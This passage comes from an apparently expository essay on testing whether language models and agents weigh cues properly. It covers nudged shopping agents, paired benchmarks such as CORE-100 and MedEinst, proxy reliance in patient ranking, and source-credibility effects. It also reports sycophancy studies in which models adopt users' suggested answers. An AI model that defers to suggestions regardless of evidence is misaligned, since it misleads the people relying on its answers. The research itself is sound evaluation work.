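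The malaria example shows the difficulty. *Post-Travel Evaluation of the Ill Traveler* (Huits, Hamer and Libman, 2026), a chapter of the official US handbook on travel medicine, tells clinicians to rule out malaria in every patient who develops a fever after returning from an area where it is endemic. It calls malaria the most common cause of acute undifferentiated fever after travel to sub-Saharan Africa. A fever is undifferentiated when no symptom points clearly to one part of the body, though a mild cough is compatible with it. Malaria can also cause prominent respiratory symptoms, and the most dangerous form usually appears 6 to 30 days after infection, which fits the young man's trip. The chapter also warns clinicians not to overlook common infections while looking for exotic ones.

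Malaria figures for returning travelers vary with where they sought care. *Regional Variation in Travel-related Illness acquired in Africa, March 1997–May 2011* covers patients at a network of travel clinics, which probably see more malaria than an ordinary practice. Malaria accounted for 69% of febrile illnesses in those returning from Western Africa. *Imported diseases in travellers presenting to the emergency department* covers 253 patients, with any complaint, who had been in countries with malaria. Forty of them (15.8%) had malaria, and 38 of the 40 had been in sub-Saharan Africa. Ten travelers from that region had influenza.

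Neither group closely matches a young man with a fever and a cough, so a respiratory infection may still be his most probable diagnosis. But these figures make it hard to accept Nadkarni and Omar's description of malaria as far less probable. A good doctor could also think a respiratory infection more likely and still order a malaria test the same day, because missing malaria can be fatal. None of the four options allows that answer, because the question doesn't ask what the doctor should do next. A model that answers "malaria" is therefore marked wrong even though its answer points to the test the patient needs, and the model marked correct for "respiratory infection" may not mention the danger of malaria.

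In this case, the changed answer shows that the trip influenced the model, but not that it used a shortcut. One doubtful example does not discredit the other 99 cases, and models and clinicians still differed widely on identical questions. Many of the clinicians who chose the suggested diagnosis seem to have regarded the detail as a distraction. They attributed 61% of those answers to anchoring on a case detail and 33% to judging the diagnosis most probable.

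### Nudges to AI agents

Nadkarni and Omar ran every model without reasoning because many models in their panel had no reasoning mode. Reasoning might have reduced the effect, but experiments on AI agents, which take actions for a user, suggest that whether it does depends on the cue. These experiments use nudges, which change how a website or game presents the options without removing any of them.

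*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth et al., 2026) tested 3,600 agents in a simulated online supermarket. The agents ran on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and each chose between two products in each of six categories. For some agents, the store preselected one product in each pair. For others, it labeled one product as having the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers varied which product received these nudges, so agents that ignored them would choose the nudged product about 50% of the time, as the control group did.

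Agents kept the preselected product 92% of the time with reasoning off and 86% of the time with high reasoning. Their rate of choosing the product with the customer-satisfaction label rose from 96% to 98%. Some individual models changed more than these averages. Reasoning reduced the rate at which Gemini 3.5 Flash kept preselected products from 84% to 48%, which is no higher than chance. It raised the rate at which GPT-5.4-mini chose products with the customer-satisfaction label from 91% to 99%.

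These rates imply far more flips than ICE-Guard found. If agents keep the preselected product 92% of the time whichever product it is, moving the preselection to the other product must change at least 84% of their choices. But the user had asked only for the agent's "preferred product" and gave no price limit or other criterion, so most choices were close to a tie, like the borderline loan files, and a weak cue was enough to settle them. Customer satisfaction is also a sensible reason to choose between similar groceries, whereas preselection gives no information about the product.

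In a game with known payoffs, researchers can tell helpful nudges from harmful ones. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, adapted a game in which players choose among baskets of hidden prizes and spend points to look inside. The researchers later extended the work to fourteen models in *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (2026), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. One nudge reduced the points needed to look at a randomly chosen kind of prize. When that prize was a poor one to check, people followed the nudge 57% of the time and most models 83–100% of the time, according to Dolan (2026), in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*. Some reasoning models came closer to human levels of sensitivity across the nudges, but they did so inconsistently and used much more computation.

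Another nudge offered players a default basket before they had looked at anything. People took it about 88% of the time, and several models took it 99–100% of the time. The default was a good choice because it was the basket with the most prizes, regardless of their value. In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4o Mini averaged 143 points when it had no default and gathered evidence for itself, less than the 150 it would have earned by choosing at random. Following the default raised its average to 180, close to the best possible score of about 184 and similar to the human average of 175.

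## Requiring the decision to change when the evidence changes

Suppose the bank's model refused every application. Reversing the manager's recommendation would never change its decision, so its flip rate would be zero and it would pass the cue-change test. It would also score 100% on a test made up entirely of applicants who had defaulted on earlier loans. To check that the decision changes with the evidence, the tester must pair each of those files with a copy in which only the default has been removed. A model that uses the repayment record will refuse the original and approve the copy, while the model that always refuses will get every copy wrong.

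### The car-wash question

The best-known example is the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away, which spread on social media in February 2026. The short distance is a cue that favors walking. The errand is the intended evidence, and it favors driving because the car has to be at the car wash.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to each model ten times. Five models answered "drive" every time, and 33 never did. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5% chose "drive." In an earlier single run, 11 models had correctly answered "drive," including Perplexity's Sonar. Sonar's stated reason was that producing the food to replace the calories burned by walking pollutes more than driving 50 meters. In all ten later runs, it gave the same reason but answered "walk."

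Sonar's first answer was correct for a reason unrelated to washing a car. A model that always recommends driving would also get the question right. To detect this shortcut, a tester can ask about going to the same car wash to buy a gift card, a trip for which walking makes more sense.

Several recent benchmarks do not pair each task with a version that has a different correct decision. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,145 requests that are impossible as stated, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, along with numbers that could lead a model to start calculating. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, spotted the problem and declined in 54.8% of cases. A model gets credit only if it identifies the problem, so it cannot score well by refusing everything. But it might score well by looking for an impossibility in every request, and the benchmark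 has no feasible requests to show how often such a model would object needlessly. The researchers also favored requests that had already made a model fail, so they do not offer 54.8% as an estimate of everyday performance. *BrainBench* (2026) scores each of its 100 brainteasers separately, and models averaged 40% on those with a hidden physical requirement like the one at the car wash.

### Scoring a case together with its twin

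Li and colleagues call the version in which the requirement applies "Active" and the other version "Removed." A model can respond to the pair in four ways.

| Washing the car (Active) | Buying a gift card (Removed) | Name of the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | Walk | Selective |
| Drive | Drive | Over-activation: applying the requirement where it is absent |
| Walk | Walk | Under-activation: missing the requirement where it applies |
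| Walk | Drive | Reversed |

A test that asks only about washing the car gives full marks to a model that drives on both errands.

To score many pairs, let p_A be the share of Active answers that choose the action the requirement calls for, here driving. Let p_R be the share of Removed answers that choose that same action, which is now the wrong one. Then:

selectivity: S = p_A − p_R

over-activation: OA = p_R

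under-activation: UA = 1 − p_A

selective balanced accuracy: SBA = ½ × [p_A + (1 − p_R)] = (1 + S)/2

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two versions. A model that always drives has p_A = p_R = 1, so its selectivity is 0 and its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as for a model that always walks.

One-sided accuracy, the score on Active versions alone, is p_A. Subtracting the balanced accuracy from it gives the bias:

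p_A − SBA = ½ × (p_A + p_R − 1) = ½ × [p_R − (1 − p_A)] = ½ × (OA − UA)

Claude Opus 4.6 chose the required action in 100% of Active answers and 18% of Removed ones. Its selectivity is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82, and its balanced accuracy is ½ × (1.00 + 0.82) = 0.91. One-sided accuracy overstates balanced accuracy by ½ × (0.18 − 0) = 0.09.

One-sided tests can also understate a model's accuracy. A model that drives in 60% of Active answers and 10% of Removed ones has a one-sided accuracy of 60% and a balanced accuracy of 75%. One-sided tests overstate accuracy only if the model over-applies requirements more often than it misses them, and we need data to know which error is more common.

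### Results on 100 pairs

Li and colleagues built HOB, a set of 500 prompts about everyday choices with hidden requirements, and ran 14 models on it. The models were right in 84.2% of trials in which a requirement applied, but in only 61.5% when the requirement was that some object be at the destination, as in the car wash question. In 19 scenarios written with three strengths of cue, accuracy rose as the cue weakened, from 70.0% with the strongest ("literally 50 meters from my front door") to 84.3% with the weakest ("about 2 miles away").

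HOB also contains rewrites with the requirement removed, on which the models averaged 73.9%. But these rewrites differ in length from the originals by about ten words on average, and much of the other wording changes too, so a changed answer may have nothing to do with the requirement. The researchers therefore built CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs of scenarios, with one small edit between the two versions in each pair. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the object light enough to carry. Five trained annotators judged each version of 141 candidate scenarios, and none saw two versions of the same scenario in one round. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least four annotators agreed on the best action in each version and two auditors agreed that only the intended fact had changed. They dropped scenarios with a disputable requirement, including one that overlooked that household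 bleach can chlorinate a pool.

Ten models then chose between two labeled actions, seven times for each version. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Selectivity | p_A | p_R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.938 | 0.876 [0.82 to 0.92] | 0.99 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.921 | 0.843 [0.78 to 0.90] | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.913 | 0.826 [0.75 to 0.89] | 0.99 | 0.17 |
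| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.908 | 0.816 [0.74 to 0.89] | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.897 | 0.795 [0.72 to 0.86] | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.857 | 0.714 [0.62 to 0.80] | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.826 | 0.653 [0.58 to 0.72] | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.819 | 0.637 [0.56 to 0.71] | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.805 | 0.610 [0.52 to 0.70] | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.705 | 0.410 [0.31 to 0.51] | 0.80 | 0.39 |
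| Human raters | 0.933 | 0.867 | 0.96 | 0.10 |

One-sided accuracy overstates the performance of all ten models, by between 0.043 (DeepSeek R1) and 0.111 (GPT-5.4). Ranking the models by balanced accuracy instead moves Claude Opus 4.6 from first to fourth, GPT-5.4 from seventh to ninth, and DeepSeek R1 from fifth to second. The top four models' intervals overlap so much that another 100 scenarios could easily reorder them. The choice of measure matters more clearly for DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are about 2 points apart on Active versions but 13 points apart in selectivity.

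Some of this bias comes from the scenarios rather than the models. The human raters over-applied the requirement in 9.8% of ratings and missed it in 3.5%, so one-sided accuracy would overstate their performance too, by about 0.03. They also found the Removed versions less natural, rating them 3.3 to 3.6 out of 5 depending on the round, compared with about 4.0 to 4.2 for the Active versions. Odd wording may therefore explain some of the models' extra errors on the Removed versions.

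The human selectivity of 0.867 is too high to be a fair reference, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the scenarios. They kept only scenarios where at least four of five raters agreed on each version, so the raters' p_A had to be at least 0.80 and their p_R at most 0.20. That guaranteed a selectivity of at least 0.60, and a new group of raters would probably score below 0.867. Nine of the ten models score below 0.867, but the intervals of three of those nine include it, so only six are clearly below it.

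Over-activation was about equally common for every type of requirement, at 19–28%. Under-activation was concentrated in the 16 scenarios where an object had to be at the destination. In these, the models chose the required action 73% of the time, compared with 92–100% for other types. GPT-5.4 chose it 47% of the time in these scenarios and 100% of the time in all the others. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes in those 16 scenarios, so not all strong models show the original car-wash failure.

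### Varying the distance

A pair shows only whether the decision changes. With open models, Li and colleagues could also measure how strongly a model leaned each way, by comparing the probabilities of the two answers:

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score favors walking and a negative one favors driving. The researchers calculated it for seven models at 14 distances from 10 meters to 100 kilometers, once for a trip to the car wash and once for a coffee shop, where distance should matter. Changing only the number avoids a problem with the earlier tests of this question, whose results depended on what text replaced the distance.

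If the need for the car settled the decision, the car-wash curve would be flat and below zero, because distance would be irrelevant. If the need for the car were only one influence alongside distance, the car-wash curve would have the same shape as the coffee curve but sit lower:

s_wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ, with δ below zero

The results looked like the second pattern. The correlation between the two curves was 0.80 to 0.97, and the car-wash curve was lower by an average of 2.0 to 10.1, depending on the model. The six models that favored walking to a nearby car wash switched to driving at distances between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. Qwen3-32B, for instance, first favored driving at 2 kilometers for the car wash and at 5 kilometers for coffee, so the errand made a difference, but the model still favored walking to the car wash on shorter trips.

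GPT-OSS-120B favored driving to the car wash at every distance, yet its score also fell as distance grew. At 10 meters it scored +0.9 for coffee, a weak preference for walking, and −2.1 for the car wash, so a modest shift was enough to produce the right answer. In Wunderlich's test, where models had to give a reason, it was right in only 1 of 10 runs. The sweeps measured which answer the models favored before they had written anything, and they might answer differently after reasoning.

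The curves do not show a fixed offset, because the gap between them varied. For Qwen3-8B, it was 8.8 at 10 meters and 4.9 on average. Their strong correlation does not show a fixed offset either, since any two curves that fall steadily with distance will be strongly correlated. A model can also answer correctly without a flat curve. If its curve slopes but stays below zero, it gives the right answer at every distance. When the researchers varied the price at a cheaper shop that could not provide the service, five of six models chose correctly at every price, although price still affected their scores.

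Li and colleagues found similar curves for trips to a gas station and a tire shop. The tire case is doubtful because they count driving on a flat tire as correct, even though their own list of hidden requirements includes it as an example of an action that a violated precondition rules out.

### Forced choices and misinformed graders

CORE-100 makes the model pick one of two actions. In a real conversation, the model might recommend driving but add that walking is fine for a gift card, or ask what the trip is for. The scoring also treats both errors as equally bad, although driving 50 meters for a gift card only wastes a little fuel, while walking to a car wash without the car achieves nothing. A bank would also treat refusing a good applicant differently from lending to a bad one. Over-activation and under-activation are therefore worth reporting separately.

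Free-form answers would allow more natural behavior, but someone has to grade them, and a language model can grade them badly. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 CORE-100 responses whose chosen action they already knew. When the grader received only the question, the correct answer and the response, it graded all 480 correctly. In another run, they also gave it the requirement from the Active version, such as "drive-through requires a vehicle." It still graded all 360 responses correctly where that requirement applied, but on the Removed versions, where the requirement didn't apply, it marked 95 of the 96 correct answers wrong.

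A tester who relied on this grader would find over-activation almost everywhere, but most of these findings would be grader errors. The CORE-100 results avoid this problem because a simple program reads the labeled choice. HOB used a model as its grader but told it when the requirement no longer applied. Two people who regraded a sample agreed with HOB's grader on 75% and 87% of the Removed items, compared with 89–97% of the others. The 73.9% accuracy on HOB's rewrites is therefore uncertain.

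Another objection is that scoring pairs adds little information beyond two separate accuracy scores. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026), a study of hate-speech classifiers, tested this on published pairs of texts. The share of pairs with both answers right was within 0.008 of the product of the two separate accuracies, which is the share expected if the errors were unrelated. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) earlier proposed comparing a model's consistency with what an equally accurate model could achieve.

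This objection doesn't affect selectivity, which uses only the two separate accuracies. In CORE-100, however, individual pairs reveal more than those accuracies do. Llama 4 Scout's most common answer was wrong for 20 of the Active versions and 40 of the Removed ones. If these errors were unrelated, the model would have been wrong on both versions of about 8 scenarios (0.20 × 0.40 × 100), but it was wrong on both versions of only one. In 58 scenarios it chose the same action for both versions, as a model would if it ignored the edited fact.

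### Reversing the diagnosis in medical cases

A tester can also replace the deciding fact with one that points to a different answer. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions built this way, covering 49 diseases. In one control case, a 22-year-old smoker has sudden, stabbing chest pain and a history of collapsed lung, and the right diagnosis is another collapsed lung. The "trap" version replaces that history with a past blood clot in a deep vein, and the right diagnosis becomes a clot in the lung. Both versions mention a relative who had a collapsed lung, a cue that favors the original diagnosis.

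The main measure, the bias trap rate, covers only pairs in which the model got the control right:

trap rate = (control right, and trap given the control's diagnosis) ÷ (control right)

The table shows four of the models that Chen and colleagues tested. The last column is the share of pairs in which the model got both cases right, divided by the share in which it got the control right.

| Model | Control right | Both right | Trap rate | Trap right when control right |
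|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% | 29% |
| Lingshu-7B, a small medical model | 14.9% | 3.2% | 36.7% | 21% |

When GPT-5 had diagnosed the control case correctly, it kept that diagnosis after the evidence changed 52% of the time, switched to the right one 29% of the time, and gave a third diagnosis the remaining 19%. Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models can be more vulnerable because they have learned typical cases so well that they overlook evidence against them. The last column weakens this conclusion, because GPT-5 has a higher trap rate than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but the two were equally likely to switch to the right diagnosis. Claude's errors were more often a third disease. Lingshu-7B has the lowest trap rate of the four models but rarely got both cases right.

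The low scores partly reflect how hard the cases are. The researchers picked cases for which their source dataset assigned almost the same probability to the right diagnosis and its closest rival. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and accepted 96.1% as valid. But the paper doesn't report how often physicians diagnose both versions correctly, so it is unclear how far the models fall short of physicians. A doctor seeing the young smoker would probably investigate both possibilities, as with the traveler who might have malaria, but the test accepts only one.

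Three of the tested models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had also helped choose the pairs. A pair was eligible only if at least two of the three judged that the trap version pointed to the new diagnosis. Models may therefore recognize the right diagnosis when someone suggests it but fail to reach it themselves, though their judging may also have been too lenient.

### Knowledge that a model has but does not use

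A model can fail a pair because it doesn't know the relevant fact or because it doesn't apply it. CORE-100 includes a version of each scenario that states the requirement, such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry," and another that adds an irrelevant remark about the couch's fabric. Stating the requirement raised accuracy by 16 points for Llama 4 Scout and 12 for GPT-OSS-120B, compared with adding the irrelevant remark. These models could use the requirement when it was stated. Wu and colleagues similarly found that models which had gone along with an impossible request could often supply the relevant common-sense knowledge when asked about it outside the task.

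Questions with numerical answers allow a more direct check. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open models which of two rivers is longer, which of two cities has more people, and similar questions about eight other kinds of things. They also asked each model for the length, population or other relevant number for each item. Ranking the two items by the model's own numbers gave more correct answers than the model's direct choices. Larger models chose better, but better knowledge did not explain this, since Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave more accurate numbers than some much larger models.

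The direct choices depended partly on which item came first in the question, which was more famous, and which was more closely associated with words like "longest." These cues often agree with the truth. Mount Everest, for example, is famous because it is the tallest mountain. So the researchers also analyzed a balanced subset in which each cue favored the right answer half the time, independently of the other cues and of whether the model's own numbers were right. For each cue, they divided accuracy when it favored the right answer by accuracy when it favored the wrong one, so a ratio of 1 means the cue made no difference. The ratio for order was almost 2 in the small model Qwen3-1.7B, and the ratio for fame was about 1.1 to 1.25 across the models. The ratio for the model's own numbers was about 1.5 in the largest models.

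A simple formula based only on these surface cues predicted the smallest models' choices better than the models' own numbers did. Letting the Qwen3 models reason before answering raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 points. But in many of the explanations the researchers read, the model seemed to settle on an answer first and then produce numbers to justify it.

The comparison somewhat favors the numbers, because the researchers kept the most confident of three estimates for each item but scored the direct choices across all wordings of the question. The largest models had only 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to today's leading systems. The larger models relied more on their numbers when the numbers were accurate and far apart, and more on surface cues when the numbers were poor. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that this can be rational. A model with only a vague idea of two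 rivers' lengths may do better by picking the famous one.

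## Comparing a cue's influence with what the cue is worth

On the warranted-reliance view, some cues, such as a river's fame, are informative, so a model that changes its decision because of a cue is not necessarily making an error. The tester should compare the weight the model gives the cue with the weight the data warrant.

A cue's worth depends on how much the model can learn from the rest of the file. In the 1,000 invented loan files, the manager is right 900 times, and so is the model that reads the evidence clumsily. They disagree on 180 files, and each is right on 90 of those, so this model should give the manager's note as much weight as its own reading. A model that read the repayment record perfectly should give the note no weight.

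The Brunswik lens model is a standard way to make this comparison in psychology. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) describes it as treating a judgment as a weighted sum of cues and comparing the judge's weights with how well each cue predicts the outcome. People also get these weights wrong, so human decisions are not a safe standard for a language model.

### A ranking task with a known answer

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, made the comparison in a task where they knew the right weights. Each prompt described two simulated patients using numeric fields with clinical names, and the model chose which patient to treat first. In the main version, each patient had twelve fields. Eight always contributed to the patient's true risk. The other four were proxies, fields whose values tend to differ between two groups, though the prompt never gave a patient's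 group. The researchers could set the share of variation in true risk that came from the proxies, from zero to about a third. The prompt also listed 80 other patients with their risk scores, so a model could work out how much weight each field deserved.

To measure reliance, the researchers changed one patient's proxies to the values that patient would have had in the other group and left everything else alone:

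reliance = 100 × [P(choose the patient | proxies as in group 1) − P(choose the patient | proxies as in group 0)]

They averaged this over 99 pairs of patients, showing each pair in both orders. They then tested two references with the same replacement. One was the true rule, which shows what someone who knew the real weights would do. The other was a reference learner, a Bayesian linear regression fitted to the same 80 examples, which shows how much reliance those examples support.

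The table gives reliance in percentage points at four levels of proxy value.

| | Proxies add nothing | Add a little | Add more | Add most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rule | 0 | 6 | 17 | 27 |
| Reference learner | 0 | 4 | 13 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21 | 21 | 26 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24 | 22 | 25 | 21 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 25 | 28 | 28 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29 | 32 | 32 | 32 |

All four models relied on the proxies when the proxies were worthless, and barely changed when they became useful. Wu and Xiao summarize this with a tracking slope, γ, which they get by fitting a line through the four levels:

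model's reliance = α + γ × learner's reliance

A slope of 1 means the model adds one point of reliance for every point the learner adds, and a slope of 0 means it does not adjust. Across four models and two sets of field names, the eight fitted slopes ranged from −0.08 to 0.15. The pooled slope for Sonnet, DeepSeek and Qwen was 0.05. A repeat measurement of GPT-5.6 Terra gave 0.28, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.53. A slope of 1 would not be enough on its own to show warranted reliance, because a model with γ = 1 and α = 20 would adjust perfectly and still rely on the proxies 20 points too much at every level.

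### One audit result, three possible verdicts

DeepSeek's reliance was 24 points when the learner's was zero and 21 points when the learner's was 23. The first is almost entirely over-reliance, and the second is close to what the examples warrant. An audit that only measured how often decisions changed would produce similar results for both. If the examples had supported a reliance of 40 points, 21 would have been under-reliance.

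A result near zero is just as ambiguous. In one version, Wu and Xiao gave no examples and named the proxies after social conditions, such as "neighborhood care access." Sonnet's reliance on the proxies was −1.0 points when they added nothing, and −0.5 when it would have been 10.1 under the true rule. A flip-rate audit would pass Sonnet both times, even though Sonnet ignored useful information in the second case. But without examples, Sonnet had little way of learning that the information was useful.

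Accuracy does not distinguish these cases either. In a six-field version, Sonnet had similar error rates with two sets of examples (27.3% and 25.8%), but its reliance was +10.1 points with one set and −8.1 with the other.

Part of the over-reliance came from treating bigger numbers as signs of greater need. The researchers divided each worthless proxy into four bands, labeled either "level 1" to "level 4" or with arbitrary two-letter codes. Sonnet's reliance was 8.6 points with the levels and −1.5 with the codes, and Qwen's was 26.8 and 10.1. GPT-5.6 Terra showed a smaller difference in the same direction, and DeepSeek's difference could be due to chance. Sonnet did not work out the scoring weights from examples, but when the prompt stated the scoring rule and its weights, its reliance on worthless proxies was exactly zero and it made almost no ranking errors.

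These results would fit a model that added up all twelve numbers. Such a model would rely on the proxies by the same amount at every level, because the researchers reused the same pairs of patients. The four models ranked patients poorly. When the proxies added nothing, they were wrong on 30–38% of pairs, compared with 2% for the learner, although the learner had an advantage because the researchers built a linear rule and the correct amount of noise into it. The study measured reliance only on the proxies, so it does not show that models misjudge group-linked fields more than other fields. Still, a model that adds up everything would disadvantage one group whenever that group's numbers were lower.

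### Which properties of a source sway a model

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, studied cues about where information comes from. They wrote 500 fictional cases with conflicting reports, such as whether a binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet, and varied five properties:

- the source's track record, either 7 or 4 correct reports out of 8
- the quality of the current evidence, which identified the object fully or only in part
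- independence, meaning whether reports came from separate original records or from the same one
- the time of the event that a report described
- the order of the reports in the text

The researchers compared versions of a case that differed in one property and measured how far the model's choices moved. If sources A and B support different answers, the effect of track record is:

effect = 100 × [P(choose B's answer | B has the better record) − P(choose B's answer | A has the better record)]

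The table shows six of the 13 models on the 300 most tightly controlled cases. An effect of 100 means the model always sides with the source that has the better record. A negative number for text order means the model favored the answer reported last. In separate prompts, the models were asked which source had the better record.

| Model | Identifies the better source | Track record | Independence | Event time | Text order |
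|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 99.8 | −0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 | 52.3 | −43.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 44.2 | −8.2 |

All six models could nearly always identify the better source, but the extent to which this knowledge determined their choices ranged from not at all to completely. Evidence quality shifted choices by at most 15 points in any model. How much weight a model gave a cue also depended on how the case was arranged. Source independence barely affected GPT-6 Sol's choices in the main design, but it shifted them by 42 points in a simpler comparison between two speakers who shared one original record and two who had separate records.

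Some of the models that ignored track records could use them. Across all 500 cases, restating the relevant facts before the question raised Qwen3.5-27B's track-record effect from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Organizing those facts by source and adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64.4 points.

Zhang and colleagues assign no correct answer to these choices, so the effects measure how much a cue influences a model, not whether that influence is warranted. Some cues, however, clearly should have no influence. The reports state their times, so their order in the text adds no information, and Qwen3.5-27B's 44-point response to it is over-reliance. Repeating a report adds no evidence either, but it moved Claude Opus 4.7's choices by 17 points.

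Track record is harder to judge. If we take the records at face value, the odds in favor of the better source's answer are:

(7/8 × 4/8) ÷ (1/8 × 4/8) = 7

Odds of 7 to 1 would by themselves justify following that source every time, as GPT-6 Sol does, but each case also includes a trusted record from earlier in the day. A model that assigned a very low probability to the binder having moved could reasonably follow that record whichever source was better. The cases do not give the probability of a move, so even in this constructed task it is uncertain how much the cue should affect the answer.

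### Cues that predict but may not be used

A cue can be improper because it does not predict the right answer, as with text order, and we can test this with data. A cue can also be improper because a law or policy forbids its use, however well it predicts, so measuring its predictive value does not settle whether a model may use it.

Suppose banks in two countries have identical records, in which an applicant's age predicts default. One country lets lenders use age and the other forbids it, so using age is proper in only one of them, even though it predicts default equally well in both. More data would give a better estimate of how well age predicts default, but would not show whether lenders may use it.

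US lending rules contain both kinds of provision. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a lender may not consider a prohibited basis, such as race or religion, in any system for evaluating creditworthiness. A statistically sound scoring system may use age as a predictor, but it may not count an elderly applicant's age against them. If old age predicted default, a model that gave it exactly the weight the data warranted would break this rule. Commentary from the CFPB, the US regulator for consumer finance, allows a reverse mortgage program to accept only borrowers aged 62 or older, so whether a lender may use a trait depends on how it is used as well as on the trait.

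A model should not rely on a forbidden cue at all, however predictive the cue is, so the right test is an invariance test. A tracking slope of 1 is the wrong target here because it would mean that the model uses the cue more as it becomes more predictive. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) uses an invariance test that resets a candidate's protected fields and their stand-ins to the advantaged group's values. A decision that used none of them shows a shift of exactly zero.

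Wu and Xiao leave open whether any particular use of a proxy is lawful or fair. Someone still has to decide how far a ban on using a trait extends to its proxies. A patient's neighborhood, for example, may carry information about both health and race.

The opposite mistake is to treat every difference between groups as improper. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 of them reward treating groups alike. Their own benchmark has 16,000 questions, half of which call for treating groups differently and half for treating them the same.

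Wang and colleagues also separate descriptive questions, which have factual answers, from normative ones, which depend on values that the tester has to state. One descriptive question is whether a synagogue hiring an executive director may restrict its search to Reform Jews. Employment law determines the answer, so data on how well religion predicts job performance would not help. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) uses only the normative questions, because a model can fail the descriptive ones by not knowing the facts.

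### When nobody knows what a cue is worth

People who prefer invariance tests can reply that a cue's true worth is rarely known outside a constructed task. To measure the worth of the manager's note, the bank would need to know which applicants would have repaid, but it never finds out about the ones it refused. The note's worth would also differ from branch to branch.

Even with real hospital records, Wu and Xiao had to construct the rule for which patients needed a follow-up call first, because they could not identify over-reliance without knowing how much weight each field deserved. Their rule initially gave no weight to insurer or admission source, and swapping those fields to values typical of another racial group moved Sonnet's choices by only 0.2 points. They then gave Medicaid, US public insurance for people with low incomes, enough weight to justify 10.4 points of reliance, but changing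 a patient's insurer from Blue Cross to Medicaid moved Sonnet's choices by 40.3 points.

An invariance test doesn't require a number for what the cue is worth, but the tester must still judge that the cue should have no influence. That judgment can be wrong, as with the feverish traveler who might have malaria. A model can also pass by rarely changing its answer, even when it should. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, added a suggested answer to factual questions. For half of the questions, the model's first answer had been wrong and the suggestion was correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the same suggestion came from a more credible source, such as an expert or a textbook, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 looks much better on resistance to users, but it also rejected many correct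 suggestions.

One way around the problem is to state the cue's worth in the prompt. Shapira and colleagues told models how often a source had been right before, and the models followed the source more as that figure rose. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether a person or an AI had written a text and told them what share of the texts came from AI. Bayes' rule gives the exact effect that this share should have. For example, raising it from 50% to 80% should quadruple the odds that a given text came from AI. Base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, adjusted too little, and most of the assistant versions adjusted too much. These tests tell the model what the cue is worth, and Wu and Xiao's results suggest that models do worse when they have to infer it.

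Another option is to use the model's own probabilities as the reference. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, ask a model how likely an outcome X is, how likely a piece of evidence E would be if X were true or false, and how likely X is given E. They then compare the last answer with the one that Bayes' rule derives from the others:

P(X | E) = P(E | X) × P(X) ÷ [P(E | X) × P(X) + P(E | not X) × (1 − P(X))]

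Suppose a model gives an applicant a 50% chance of repaying, and estimates that the manager recommends 90% of the applicants who would repay and 30% of those who would not. After a recommendation, it should put the chance at 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. If it answers 95%, it has given the recommendation more weight than its own estimates support. This test needs no repayment data, but it detects only inconsistency. A model that wrongly estimated that the manager was almost always right could follow every recommendation and still pass.

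## Which should win when a document contradicts what the model knows

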